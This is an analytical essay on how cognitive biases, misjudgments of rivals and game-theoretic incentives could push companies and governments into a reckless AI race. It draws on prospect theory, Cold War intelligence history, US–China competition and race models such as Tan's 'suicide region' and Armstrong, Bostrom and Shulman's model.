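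People can also be far less sensitive to the size of a loss than the gentle curve in prospect theory implies. Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks describes a survey that asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If an executive's concern grew this slowly with the size of a financial loss, a $5 trillion disaster would seem only about 20% worse than a $1 billion accident. She could estimate the probability correctly, give it the right weight and still be far too willing to release a model. An official with the same insensitivity might make the opposite mistake and block a valuable model over a minor accident because it feels nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

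These errors concern risks stated in numbers. But people who learn the odds from experience often underweight rare events, because most of them have never seen one.

### Gambling to avoid falling behind

A leader can overweight a small danger, as the formula predicts, and still take a reckless gamble if she sees the alternative as an almost certain loss. Suppose a head of government takes her country's lead in AI as her reference point and puts the cost of losing it at $1 trillion. She expects a 99% chance that a rival will overtake her country if she insists on careful testing. A crash programme would give her a 20% chance of keeping the lead, but if it failed, she would have lost the lead and spent $300 billion as well. The programme would also carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion.

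| | Test carefully | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1% | 20% |
| Lead lost | 99% ($1 trillion) | 79.9% ($1.3 trillion) |
| Disaster | None | 0.1% ($5 trillion) |
| Expected loss | $990 billion | $1,044 billion |
| Certain loss that would feel as bad | $938 billion | $850 billion |

Careful testing has an expected loss $54 billion lower, but the formula predicts that she will choose the crash programme. The last row shows why. The 1992 theory assigns weights to bad outcomes in order, starting with the worst, so the disaster gets a weight of 0.0084. The 80% chance of losing at least $1.3 trillion has a total weight of 0.669, which leaves about 0.661 for the ordinary failure. When the value function is applied to each loss and the weighted results are added, the crash programme feels as bad as losing $850 billion for certain. Careful testing feels worse because its 99% chance of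 loss has a weight of 0.945. Cutting the chance of loss from 99% to 80% removes 19 percentage points of risk but almost 28 points of weight, which more than offsets both the extra $300 billion lost in an ordinary failure and the chance of disaster.

Small changes in her beliefs reverse the choice. If she thought that careful testing left a 95% chance of losing the lead, that chance would feel as bad as a certain loss of $831 billion, and she would test. She would also test if she had already accepted that the lead was gone. She would then see the money for the crash programme as a probable loss and regaining the lead as a gain too unlikely to make up for it. The outcomes would be the same as in the original choice, but she would be counting gains and losses from a different starting point.

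This is the most plausible way for prospect theory to produce a reckless race, but it requires a leader who believes that defeat is close to certain and a crash programme that offers a real chance of avoiding it. If rushing raised the danger of disaster and did almost nothing to preserve the lead, waiting would have the higher value under the formula.

### How politicians and executives behave

Most evidence for prospect theory comes from students, and leaders might decide differently. Experience could have taught them to weigh risks better, or politics and business might attract people who like taking risks.

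In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One task was the well-known problem of choosing between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. In the loss version, 400 people will die under one programme, while the other offers a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) also put this version to members of parliament. The gain version describes the same programmes by how many people they save. A person who cares about the outcomes should give the same answer to both versions.

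Both politicians and citizens chose the gamble more often in the loss version than in the gain version. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports results for 154 politicians and for 1,557 citizens who answered online. The share choosing the gamble rose from 41% in the gain version to 80% in the loss version among politicians, and from 36% to 71% among citizens. These shifts, of 39 and 35 percentage points, are too close to say that politicians are more susceptible. The effect was clear in Belgium and Canada but uncertain in Israel, where only 29 politicians took part.

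The disease problem is closer to the crash programme than to the release of a model with a 1 in 1,000 risk, because the first two are both choices between a sure loss and a gamble that will probably turn out worse. It is therefore fairly good evidence that a politician might gamble to avoid a defeat that seems certain, but it isn't evidence of how much weight politicians give to a very small chance.

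Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament gambles for real money and hypothetical political choices. The members departed from expected utility in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but by somewhat less than other people. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, add that the members, like students, shifted between caution and gambling depending on whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss, but were less prone than students to overweight very small chances. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports another experiment in which elected politicians also broke the rules of expected utility, but less than students did. If this holds for AI, officials will overreact to a stated 1 in 1,000 risk by less than the factor of eight that the formula gives.

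Linde and Vis also asked what politicians count as a loss, and found that votes seemed to matter more than policy to politicians' reference point. An official deciding on a powerful AI system may therefore be weighing the votes she would lose after an accident against the votes she would lose if a rival country pulled ahead. Neither loss of votes is necessarily proportional to the harm.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer made the broadest comparison of leaders with the public. He collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after a correction for the number of tests. This looks like strong evidence that findings about the public carry over to leaders.

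Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, showed that the evidence that elites and the public respond alike is weaker than it looks. They removed 23 comparisons that weren't real tests of political choices and combined similar ones, which left 90. Elites and the public differed significantly in 21 of these, or 23%. More importantly, of the 139 treatments that remained before similar ones were combined, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 had one on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike. Among the 28 treatments that affected the public, elites responded differently in 12.

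That last figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting experiments with a strong effect on one group also selects cases where chance inflated that effect. The groups look similar on well-established psychological biases. Before correction for multiple tests, they differed in only 5 of the 24 comparisons on those biases, compared with 27 of the 66 on other subjects. Leaders probably share the biases in prospect theory, though it is less certain how strongly.

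In *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, List and Mason (2009) presented chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry with lotteries that carried small chances of large losses. The executives had first earned the money in other tasks, so that losing it would feel like a real loss. Both the executives and a comparison group of students often made choices far from those that expected utility theory predicts, and the executives grew more averse to risk as the extreme outcomes became more likely. List and Mason conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis substantially understates what society would pay to reduce unlikely but severe risks.

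Other executives took too much risk when the unlikely outcome was a large gain. Lefebvre and Vieider (2011) asked executives to choose between investments on behalf of shareholders, where the more volatile investment always had the lower average return. Executives paid in share options took more risk than was good for shareholders. So did those paid in long-term stock, although their pay rose and fell with the share price and gave them no obvious reason to gamble. A model based on prospect theory, including reference points and the overweighting of small chances, described their behaviour much better than expected utility did. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015), in *Skewness seeking*, found that executives and students made riskier choices when a lottery included a small chance of a large win.

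Releasing a frontier model can carry both a small chance of catastrophe and a small chance of an enormous prize, such as lasting dominance of the industry. The formula gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gain a weight of 0.014, compared with 0.0084 for an equally likely loss. This difference offsets most of the effect of loss aversion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing some amount counts only about 1.3 times as much as an equal chance of winning it. An executive who imagines the prize more vividly than the disaster could easily become reckless.

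### The case that people are too cautious

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the early 2000s that fear leads governments to regulate badly. He mainly blames probability neglect, which means that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and almost ignore how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a $20 fine, which arouses less emotion, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%.

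Few outcomes are more frightening than human extinction. Someone who reacts to it the way those people reacted to the shock will hardly care whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 10 million, the expected loss from a $5 trillion disaster is $500,000, and a government that delayed the model in the worked example would spend $2 billion to remove part of that loss.

Loss aversion adds to the problem if people take the world without the technology as their reference point. They would then count deaths caused by a new AI system as losses, and the victims could be identified. Deaths that a delayed system would have prevented would only count as missed gains, and the families would never know that the system could have saved their relatives. Status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, works in the same direction. Sheffer and colleagues asked 377 politicians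 to choose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and one with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. When the first plan was the existing policy, 69% chose it, but only 34% did when the second plan was the existing policy. Citizens showed the same bias, slightly less strongly.

Sunstein argues that a general rule of "better safe than sorry" can't correct these errors, because every option carries risks. Delaying a model that could design medicines or find security flaws leaves people ill and computers exposed. The rule seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Under the rule, every refusal to release looks responsible, while the resulting losses go unnoticed. These losses can be large. The executive who followed the formula gave up $6.75 billion on a single model, and a regulator using the same weights would do the same with the next one.

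The evidence for this argument is at least as good as the evidence that people neglect small risks. Whether the argument applies to AI depends partly on the size of the danger. If an immediate release carried a 1% chance of the disaster, the expected loss would be $50 billion, five times the gain, and refusing would be right whatever emotion motivated it. Sunstein himself accepts stronger precautions against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and much of the dispute over AI concerns risks of this kind.

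The effect of these biases also depends on what people regard as the status quo. For the public, it may be life without a new model. For a company that has promised investors a spring launch, or a government that has announced a race, it is going ahead as planned. Delay then counts as a loss, so the same biases favour speed.

A government may also reasonably care more about ruin than expected loss implies, but that concern should grow with the size of the loss. Probability weighting applies just as much to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20, which a reasoned fear of catastrophe doesn't explain.

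### What would show which error is more common in AI

None of these experiments asked the people who make decisions about AI models to make such a decision. A direct test would ask company leaders and officials how much they would pay, on society's behalf, to remove a stated risk of a $5 trillion disaster. The competing accounts predict very different answers.

| How people weigh the risk | At 1 in 4,000 | At 1 in 1,000 |
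|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1.25 billion | $5 billion |
| Prospect theory formula | $7.5 billion | $22 billion |
| Rounding to zero | Nothing | Nothing |
| Probability neglect | A large sum | Almost the same sum |

Researchers would have to look at individual answers, because the average of people who would pay nothing and people who would pay $10 billion could look sensible. They could also vary the size of the disaster. Vis and Stolwijk describe such a test, in which politicians set a budget for dealing with either 23 or 53 people who cause a nuisance. A version for AI might ask one group about an accident that kills 50,000 people and another about one that kills 50 million. To test whether fear of defeat drives leaders to gamble, researchers could describe the same race to some leaders as a lead to defend and to others as a lead already lost.

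Records of real decisions would be better evidence than hypothetical answers, which have no consequences for the people giving them. A company that spends $2 billion to cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 is acting as if a disaster would cost at least $2.7 trillion. If it then refuses to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would cut the chance by the same amount elsewhere, it is acting as if the cost were below about $13 billion. No single attitude to risk can justify both decisions. Repeated refusals like this would suggest that the company neglects small risks, while repeated spending on negligible risks would support Sunstein's view. The delays and extra computing that OpenAI accepted in August 2026 could be evidence of this kind, but only alongside the company's estimate at the time of how much danger they removed.

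The first question is whether leaders think the danger is small. If a leader put the danger of a single release at 10%, the formula would inflate that risk by less than a factor of two, and few people would round it to zero. If that leader went ahead, incentives, expected benefits or fear of a rival would be likelier explanations than either distortion.

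## Judging how close a rival is and what it intends

The worked example assumed that nobody else would release a similar model during the three months of testing. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system in that time, society faces the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster anyway, and the $2 billion spent on waiting buys nothing. If the rival holds back, testing cuts the expected loss by $3.75 billion. With q as the chance that the rival goes ahead, waiting pays for society only if:

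(1 − q) × $3.75 billion > $2 billion

This is true when q is below about 47%, leaving aside whatever society might lose if the rival took the lead.

The executive's estimate of q depends on what she thinks the rival can do and what she thinks it wants to do. Suppose she sees an 80% chance that the rival could finish such a model within three months, and a 50% chance that it would then release the model without more testing. Multiplying these gives a q of 40%, so she waits. If she put the chance of release without more testing at 75%, q would be 60% and she would release her own model. Excessive suspicion, (believing q is 60% when it is really 40%) would cost society $250 million, while excessive trust (believing it is 40% when it is really 60%) would cost $500 million.

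### Misreading an opponent

People tend to explain others' actions by their character and overlook the pressures on them, a bias psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers really thought. Readers took a pro-Castro essay as a sign of pro-Castro views even when they knew the writer had not chosen the side. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, apply this to conflicts between states and add that the error reverses when a distrusted opponent behaves well: people then credit the circumstances. An official might attribute a rival's new computing centre to ambition and its new safety rule to public pressure, so that nothing the rival did could reassure her.

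People also overestimate how clearly others can see their intentions. In 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was sure that China could see they meant it no harm. China, which had warned that it would intervene, sent almost 800,000 troops. American officials who want a lead in AI so that they can make it safe could be just as wrong to assume that China knows this is their reason.

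A related error is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. US officials might react the same way to a Chinese offer of mutual inspections at computing centres, though some of their distrust could be justified.

A subtler mistake is to treat a danger as certain when it depends on something that may not happen. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game. They had to choose in advance between a sure $30 at that stage and an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the sure $30. When the researchers offered the same prospects as a simple choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. Kahneman and Renshon think Israeli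 hawks made this mistake in the 1970s when they opposed returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The land would certainly have helped Israel in a war, but returning it made war less likely. An official could make the same mistake about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She may be right that the United States would need a crash programme if China were racing to build it, but she also has to ask how likely it is that China is racing, and whether an American crash programme would make that more likely.

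### Forgetting that rivals exist

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested the opposite error in 1999 with a game about entering a market. Each player had $10 and could keep it or enter. The market had room for two, four, six or eight winners, who shared $50, while every other entrant lost $10. Five losers together lost as much as the winners gained, so with room for four winners, the entrants as a group lost money once more than nine entered. Chance decided who won in some rounds, and a quiz or puzzles decided it in others. More players entered when skill counted. Entry was highest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. They seem to have forgotten that the other players had done the same.

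This result has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking drew in more players. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, not more. A second experiment, which ranked players by how well they did sums, found no effect.

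The difficulty of the task may explain some of the disagreement. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 2007 study by Don Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. People seem to focus on their own strengths or troubles and forget that their competitors share them. Building frontier AI is hard, so this neglect could make a rival look closer than it is. A team knows about its own failed training runs and chip shortages but sees only the models its rival releases.

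### Whether the biases favour hawks

*Why Hawks Win* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2007) lists the biases that psychologists had found over 40 years and reports that all of them favour hawks, the advisers who distrust adversaries and prefer force to concessions. Kahneman and Renshon concluded that leaders find hawks more persuasive than they deserve to be, but not that hawks are usually wrong. In a debate about AI, the hawk is the adviser who says that the rival is close behind and will show no restraint.

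According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007), the journalist Matthew Continetti replied that doves make the same errors, taking an adversary's docility at face value just as hawks take its hostility. Econlib criticizes Kahneman and Renshon for never checking whether each bias on their list could also mislead a dove. Some clearly could, since a leader can be as overconfident about a treaty as about a war. Their evidence also came from experiments that mostly had nothing to do with conflict, and by 2009 they called the pattern of biases favoring hawks a chance observation for which they had found no deep reason. The pattern is a good reason to question a hawk's advice closely, but nobody has measured how far it tilts real decisions.

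Another reply is that suspicion can be sensible. Johnson, in *Strategic Instincts*, argues that biases can help states when information is poor. According to Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?*, his main example of too little suspicion is the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, who attributed Hitler's demands to Germany's situation after the First World War and underestimated his ambition. *The paranoid optimist* gives an evolutionary explanation for such biases. When one kind of mistake has long done more harm than the other, natural selection should favour a bias towards making the less harmful one.

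Kahneman and Renshon accept that a leader may reasonably want much better than even odds before trusting a dangerous adversary. Suppose a broken agreement would harm a country four times as much as a kept one would benefit it. The country should sign only if the chance that its rival will comply is above 80%. That threshold already includes all the caution that the stakes justify. If the true chance is 90% but suspicion lowers the leader's estimate to 70%, she counts the same caution twice and rejects a good agreement.

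Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* argues that overconfidence may help a country by making it look strong. Looking strong might deter a rival, but it does not make an untested AI system safer.

### The missile gap

The best-documented misjudgment of a rival's strength began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellites. American intelligence analysts judged that year that the missile tests had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. The CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to their estimate and says a great lack of information was central to it. Analysts could not count the missiles, so they had to reason partly from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* treats as crucial the question of whether Moscow would think it feasible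 to build enough ICBMs by 1961 to impose its will on the United States.

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the forecasts that the agencies made in 1960. The last row gives the estimates that replaced them after better evidence came in.

| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
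| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Later intelligence | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The public heard the high end of this range. Newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of working launchers, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, as *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes. In late 1961, spies, intercepted communications and photographs provided the evidence for a new estimate that settled the question. The CIA's forecast for that year had been at least six times as high as the new estimate, and even the lowest forecast had been at least twice as high.

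The Air Force, which ran America's ICBMs and bombers, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat and gave the highest figures. That could reflect calculation, motivated reasoning or an honest difference of opinion, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. National security officials tend to believe false statements, which would have pushed all the forecasts upwards. But the analysts did not exaggerate everything. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the "sharp downward revision" of the ICBM figure but also finds strong support for the existing estimate of medium-range missiles.

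Two years later, analysts may have made the opposite mistake. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was even trying to match the number of American long-range weapons. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Soviet leaders may have changed their plans after 1963, in which case the analysts had read the evidence correctly at the time.

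### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. Their warnings helped start the American atomic programme. In May 1942 James Conant, one of its leaders, thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead. The German authorities decided that year against an all-out effort. American scientists achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, while the Germans had not managed one when the war in Europe ended in May 1945.

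The fear that Germany would get the atomic bomb first was wrong, but not necessarily biased. Germany had excellent physicists, uranium and a government that nobody could trust with such a weapon, so even a small chance that it would get the bomb first justified a large programme. The physicists who feared a German bomb overestimated Germany mainly because they could not see how its government had chosen to spend its money.

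In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the American bomb programme once he learned that the German threat had gone, but the programme continued, by then with Japan as its target. Its leaders had new reasons for continuing, so they had not simply failed to notice the facts. Still, a project that began because of a rival can easily outlast the threat from that rival. A government that speeds up AI for fear of China could set a date for checking whether that fear is still justified.

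Four years later, the United States badly underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Because cases like these are famous for how wrong the estimates were, they cannot show how often governments misjudge their rivals or which mistake is more common.

### The United States and China

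The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. If so, a leading American company that spent three months on tests would probably stay ahead of its Chinese competitors. Other American companies are usually much closer behind and would be more likely to overtake it. A national pause of a year, however, would be longer than the average Chinese lag. The estimate also covers only published models, so it is weak evidence of what either side has kept back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

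American officials talk openly about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach artificial general intelligence first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for a slowdown, wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese policy is ambitious in a different way. A 2017 national plan calls for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy calls for spreading AI through industry and public services. Neither sets superintelligence as a goal. China has also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

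Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as though it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. The American government has not consistently acted as though it is in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

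China is clearly competing hard in AI, but the public evidence that its government is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. Some evidence comes from Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who in September 2025 described superintelligence as the ultimate aim of AI development. Alibaba's ambition is not government policy, but Chinese leaders could adopt it quickly, especially if they came to believe that the United States was racing. The public record also can't rule out a secret programme, because analysts can't count AI research projects from the air as they eventually counted missile launchers.

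Both the claim that China is racing to build AI and the claim that it isn't serve somebody's interests. AI companies can use warnings of a Chinese race to argue for lighter regulation, and Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Government advisers may also lean towards the hawkish view. Hanania (2022) found American think-tank staff 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish than professors, and thinks that people who favour intervention tend to seek out jobs with influence. China benefits if Americans slow down because they think it isn't racing, and campaigners for a slowdown need China not to be racing for their proposals to look safe. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

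Outsiders can do some of the checking. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the scientific journals, and he correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. Chinese developers still publish many of their best models for anyone to download. If the leading developers all stopped at once, that would be a similar clue, although they might have stopped in order to charge for their models.

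## Choosing when a rival may go first

Two developers can judge the danger and each other correctly and still race into a disaster that both wanted to avoid. A reckless outcome is therefore not enough to show that the developers were biased, because it may come from their situation. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish races that better judgment would prevent from those it wouldn't.

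### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow a race

Suppose two countries are each ready to deploy an extremely powerful AI system. Whichever goes first will pay $1 trillion and, if all goes well, win a prize worth $10 trillion. The other will get nothing. Whichever country deploys, there is a 10% chance that its system will escape control, which would cost each country $100 trillion.

A country that goes first has a 90% chance of winning the prize, for an expected gain of $9 trillion. After subtracting $1 trillion in costs and an expected loss of $10 trillion from the disaster, it expects to lose $2 trillion. A country that goes second expects to lose $10 trillion, because the disaster would hit both countries. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy can't choose that outcome, so it goes first to limit its expected loss to $2 trillion.

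A worse disaster would not change the country's choice. If the disaster cost each country $1,000 trillion, going first would mean an expected loss of $92 trillion, compared with $100 trillion for going second, so going first would still be better by $8 trillion.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this result in general. Call the prize V, the chance that the system is safe π, the cost of a disaster to each player D, and the cost of deploying I. If the loser gets nothing, the expected results are:

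Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second: −(1 − π)D

Advantage of going first: πV − I

Both players face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. In the example, a country will race for any prize above $1.1 trillion, although it can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is above $12.2 trillion. Rational players deploy at an expected loss when the prize is between those figures, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". A more damaging disaster widens the region because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one. If the harm to both countries is counted, the prize would have to exceed $23.3 trillion to be worth the risk.

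Under nuclear deterrence, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid a nuclear war, so it has more reason to refrain when the war would be more destructive. In Tan's race, refraining gives no protection, because the rival's system could still destroy both countries.

If a country thinks it is more careful than its rival, the risk of catastrophe affects the comparison again, this time as a reason to hurry. Suppose the country puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it deploys and 20% if its rival does. Going second now carries an expected loss of $20 trillion, which makes going first $18 trillion better instead of $8 trillion. Tan calls the extra $10 trillion the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have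 justified building frontier systems.

A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals may be right, but if two rivals each believe this about the other, at least one is wrong and both have an extra reason to rush. Overconfidence about one's own safeguards could therefore speed up a race even between players who are otherwise rational.

More accurate estimates of the catastrophe would not stop the basic race, since the size of the catastrophe plays no part in the decision. Tan's remedies change the incentives. A regulator could require a deposit from whoever deploys, and keep it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Only the first mover would risk losing the deposit, so it would affect the decision. But to close the suicide region in the example, the deposit would have to be $200 trillion, twice what the disaster would cost each country, and nobody could pay that much.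 The two countries could instead agree to share the prize, but closing the region would require giving the loser about 48% of it. Smaller deposits and shares would narrow the region without closing it.

### When holding back lowers the danger

The size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. It matters if the rival might hold back, because a country that waits then has a chance of avoiding the disaster altogether.

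In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival will deploy. The expected loss from waiting is then $5 trillion, against $2 trillion from going first, so the country still races. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is only $1 trillion, and the country waits. It should race only if it thinks the chance is above 20%. If the disaster would cost each country $1,000 trillion, that threshold rises to 92%, and at $10,000 trillion it is 99.2%. A leader who believes that everyone's survival is at stake should therefore race only if she is almost certain that her rival will deploy. Hawks are prone to treating a possible race as a certain one, and this mistake does the most harm when the stakes are highest.

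*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a game in which restraint lowers the danger. Two countries choose at the same time between normal and accelerated development. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first to build AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. The first country gets A and the second gets B, so the first-mover advantage is A − B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

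Suppose A is $10 trillion, B is $2 trillion and x is 20%. The table gives one country's expected result, in trillions of dollars, for a small and a large shared cost.

| This country | Its rival | Shared cost of $1 trillion | Shared cost of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5.0 | 1.0 |

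When the shared cost is $1 trillion, each country gets more by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get $5 trillion each, when they could have had $6 trillion each if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

When the shared cost, c, is $5 trillion, each country does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint is stable because a country that accelerated alone would get $3.4 trillion instead of $6 trillion. Mutual acceleration is also stable. The game has this structure when c is above (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is $2.4 trillion here.

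The cancellation effect remains in the last two rows. A country whose rival accelerates gains $2.4 trillion by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is $1 trillion or $5 trillion. Tan therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mainly about what the rival is doing. He describes their game as the choice countries face before a race starts. In his own game, he assumes that the race is under way and the rival will speed up by default.

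Misjudging a rival matters far more in the game with a shared cost of $5 trillion than in the one with a shared cost of $1 trillion. In the $5 trillion game, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 52% likely to accelerate. If the true chance is 40% but suspicion raises the country's estimate to 60%, it accelerates, and its rival then has good reason to follow. Correcting the estimate could prevent that race. In the $1 trillion game, both countries would accelerate anyway, so correcting it would make no difference.

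People often argue that "if we don't build it, they will", which treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, as do Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", where cooperation is the better course if each side can rely on the other. People justify racing by assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology, and of undermining liberal democracy. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that including risks that build up over time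 in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Nobody knows which game the United States and China are in, because nobody has measured the shared cost or the first-mover advantage. The two governments may also disagree about which game it is. If one puts the shared cost at $1 trillion and the other at $5 trillion, the first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second will accelerate once it realises this. Abraham and colleagues leave out this kind of failure because they assume that both countries see the risks alike. The possibility of such a failure gives rivals a reason to compare their evidence about the danger before they bargain over limits.

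Real countries also make these decisions repeatedly, so they can punish each other for breaking an agreement. In a longer version of the game, Abraham and colleagues have the countries choose a speed in each round, with some chance that artificial general intelligence arrives in that round and ends the game. Until then, each country collects the smaller gains from ordinary progress in AI. Two countries can sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, provided that steady development brings larger gains than racing in the meantime. The threat weakens as artificial general intelligence gets closer, because fewer rounds remain to carry it out, so an agreement that holds when the technology looks ten years away could fail when it looks one year away.

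Countries can only punish cheating that they can detect, so Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification. Tan agrees that verification would help early on, when inspections could show a leading country that its rival is years behind and that there is time for safety work. Near the end of a race, however, inspections could lead a country to rush out an unsafe system if they showed that its rival was about to win.

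### How information about rivals can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found a more general danger in knowing how strong one's rivals are. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

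Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When enmity is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When it is 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own. The table uses the model's formulas with µ = 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
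|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only its own | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% |

A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to consider that it might win without cutting safety, in which case cutting it only adds danger. A team that knows it is weak has less reason to consider this, because it will probably lose unless it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the race is. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster.

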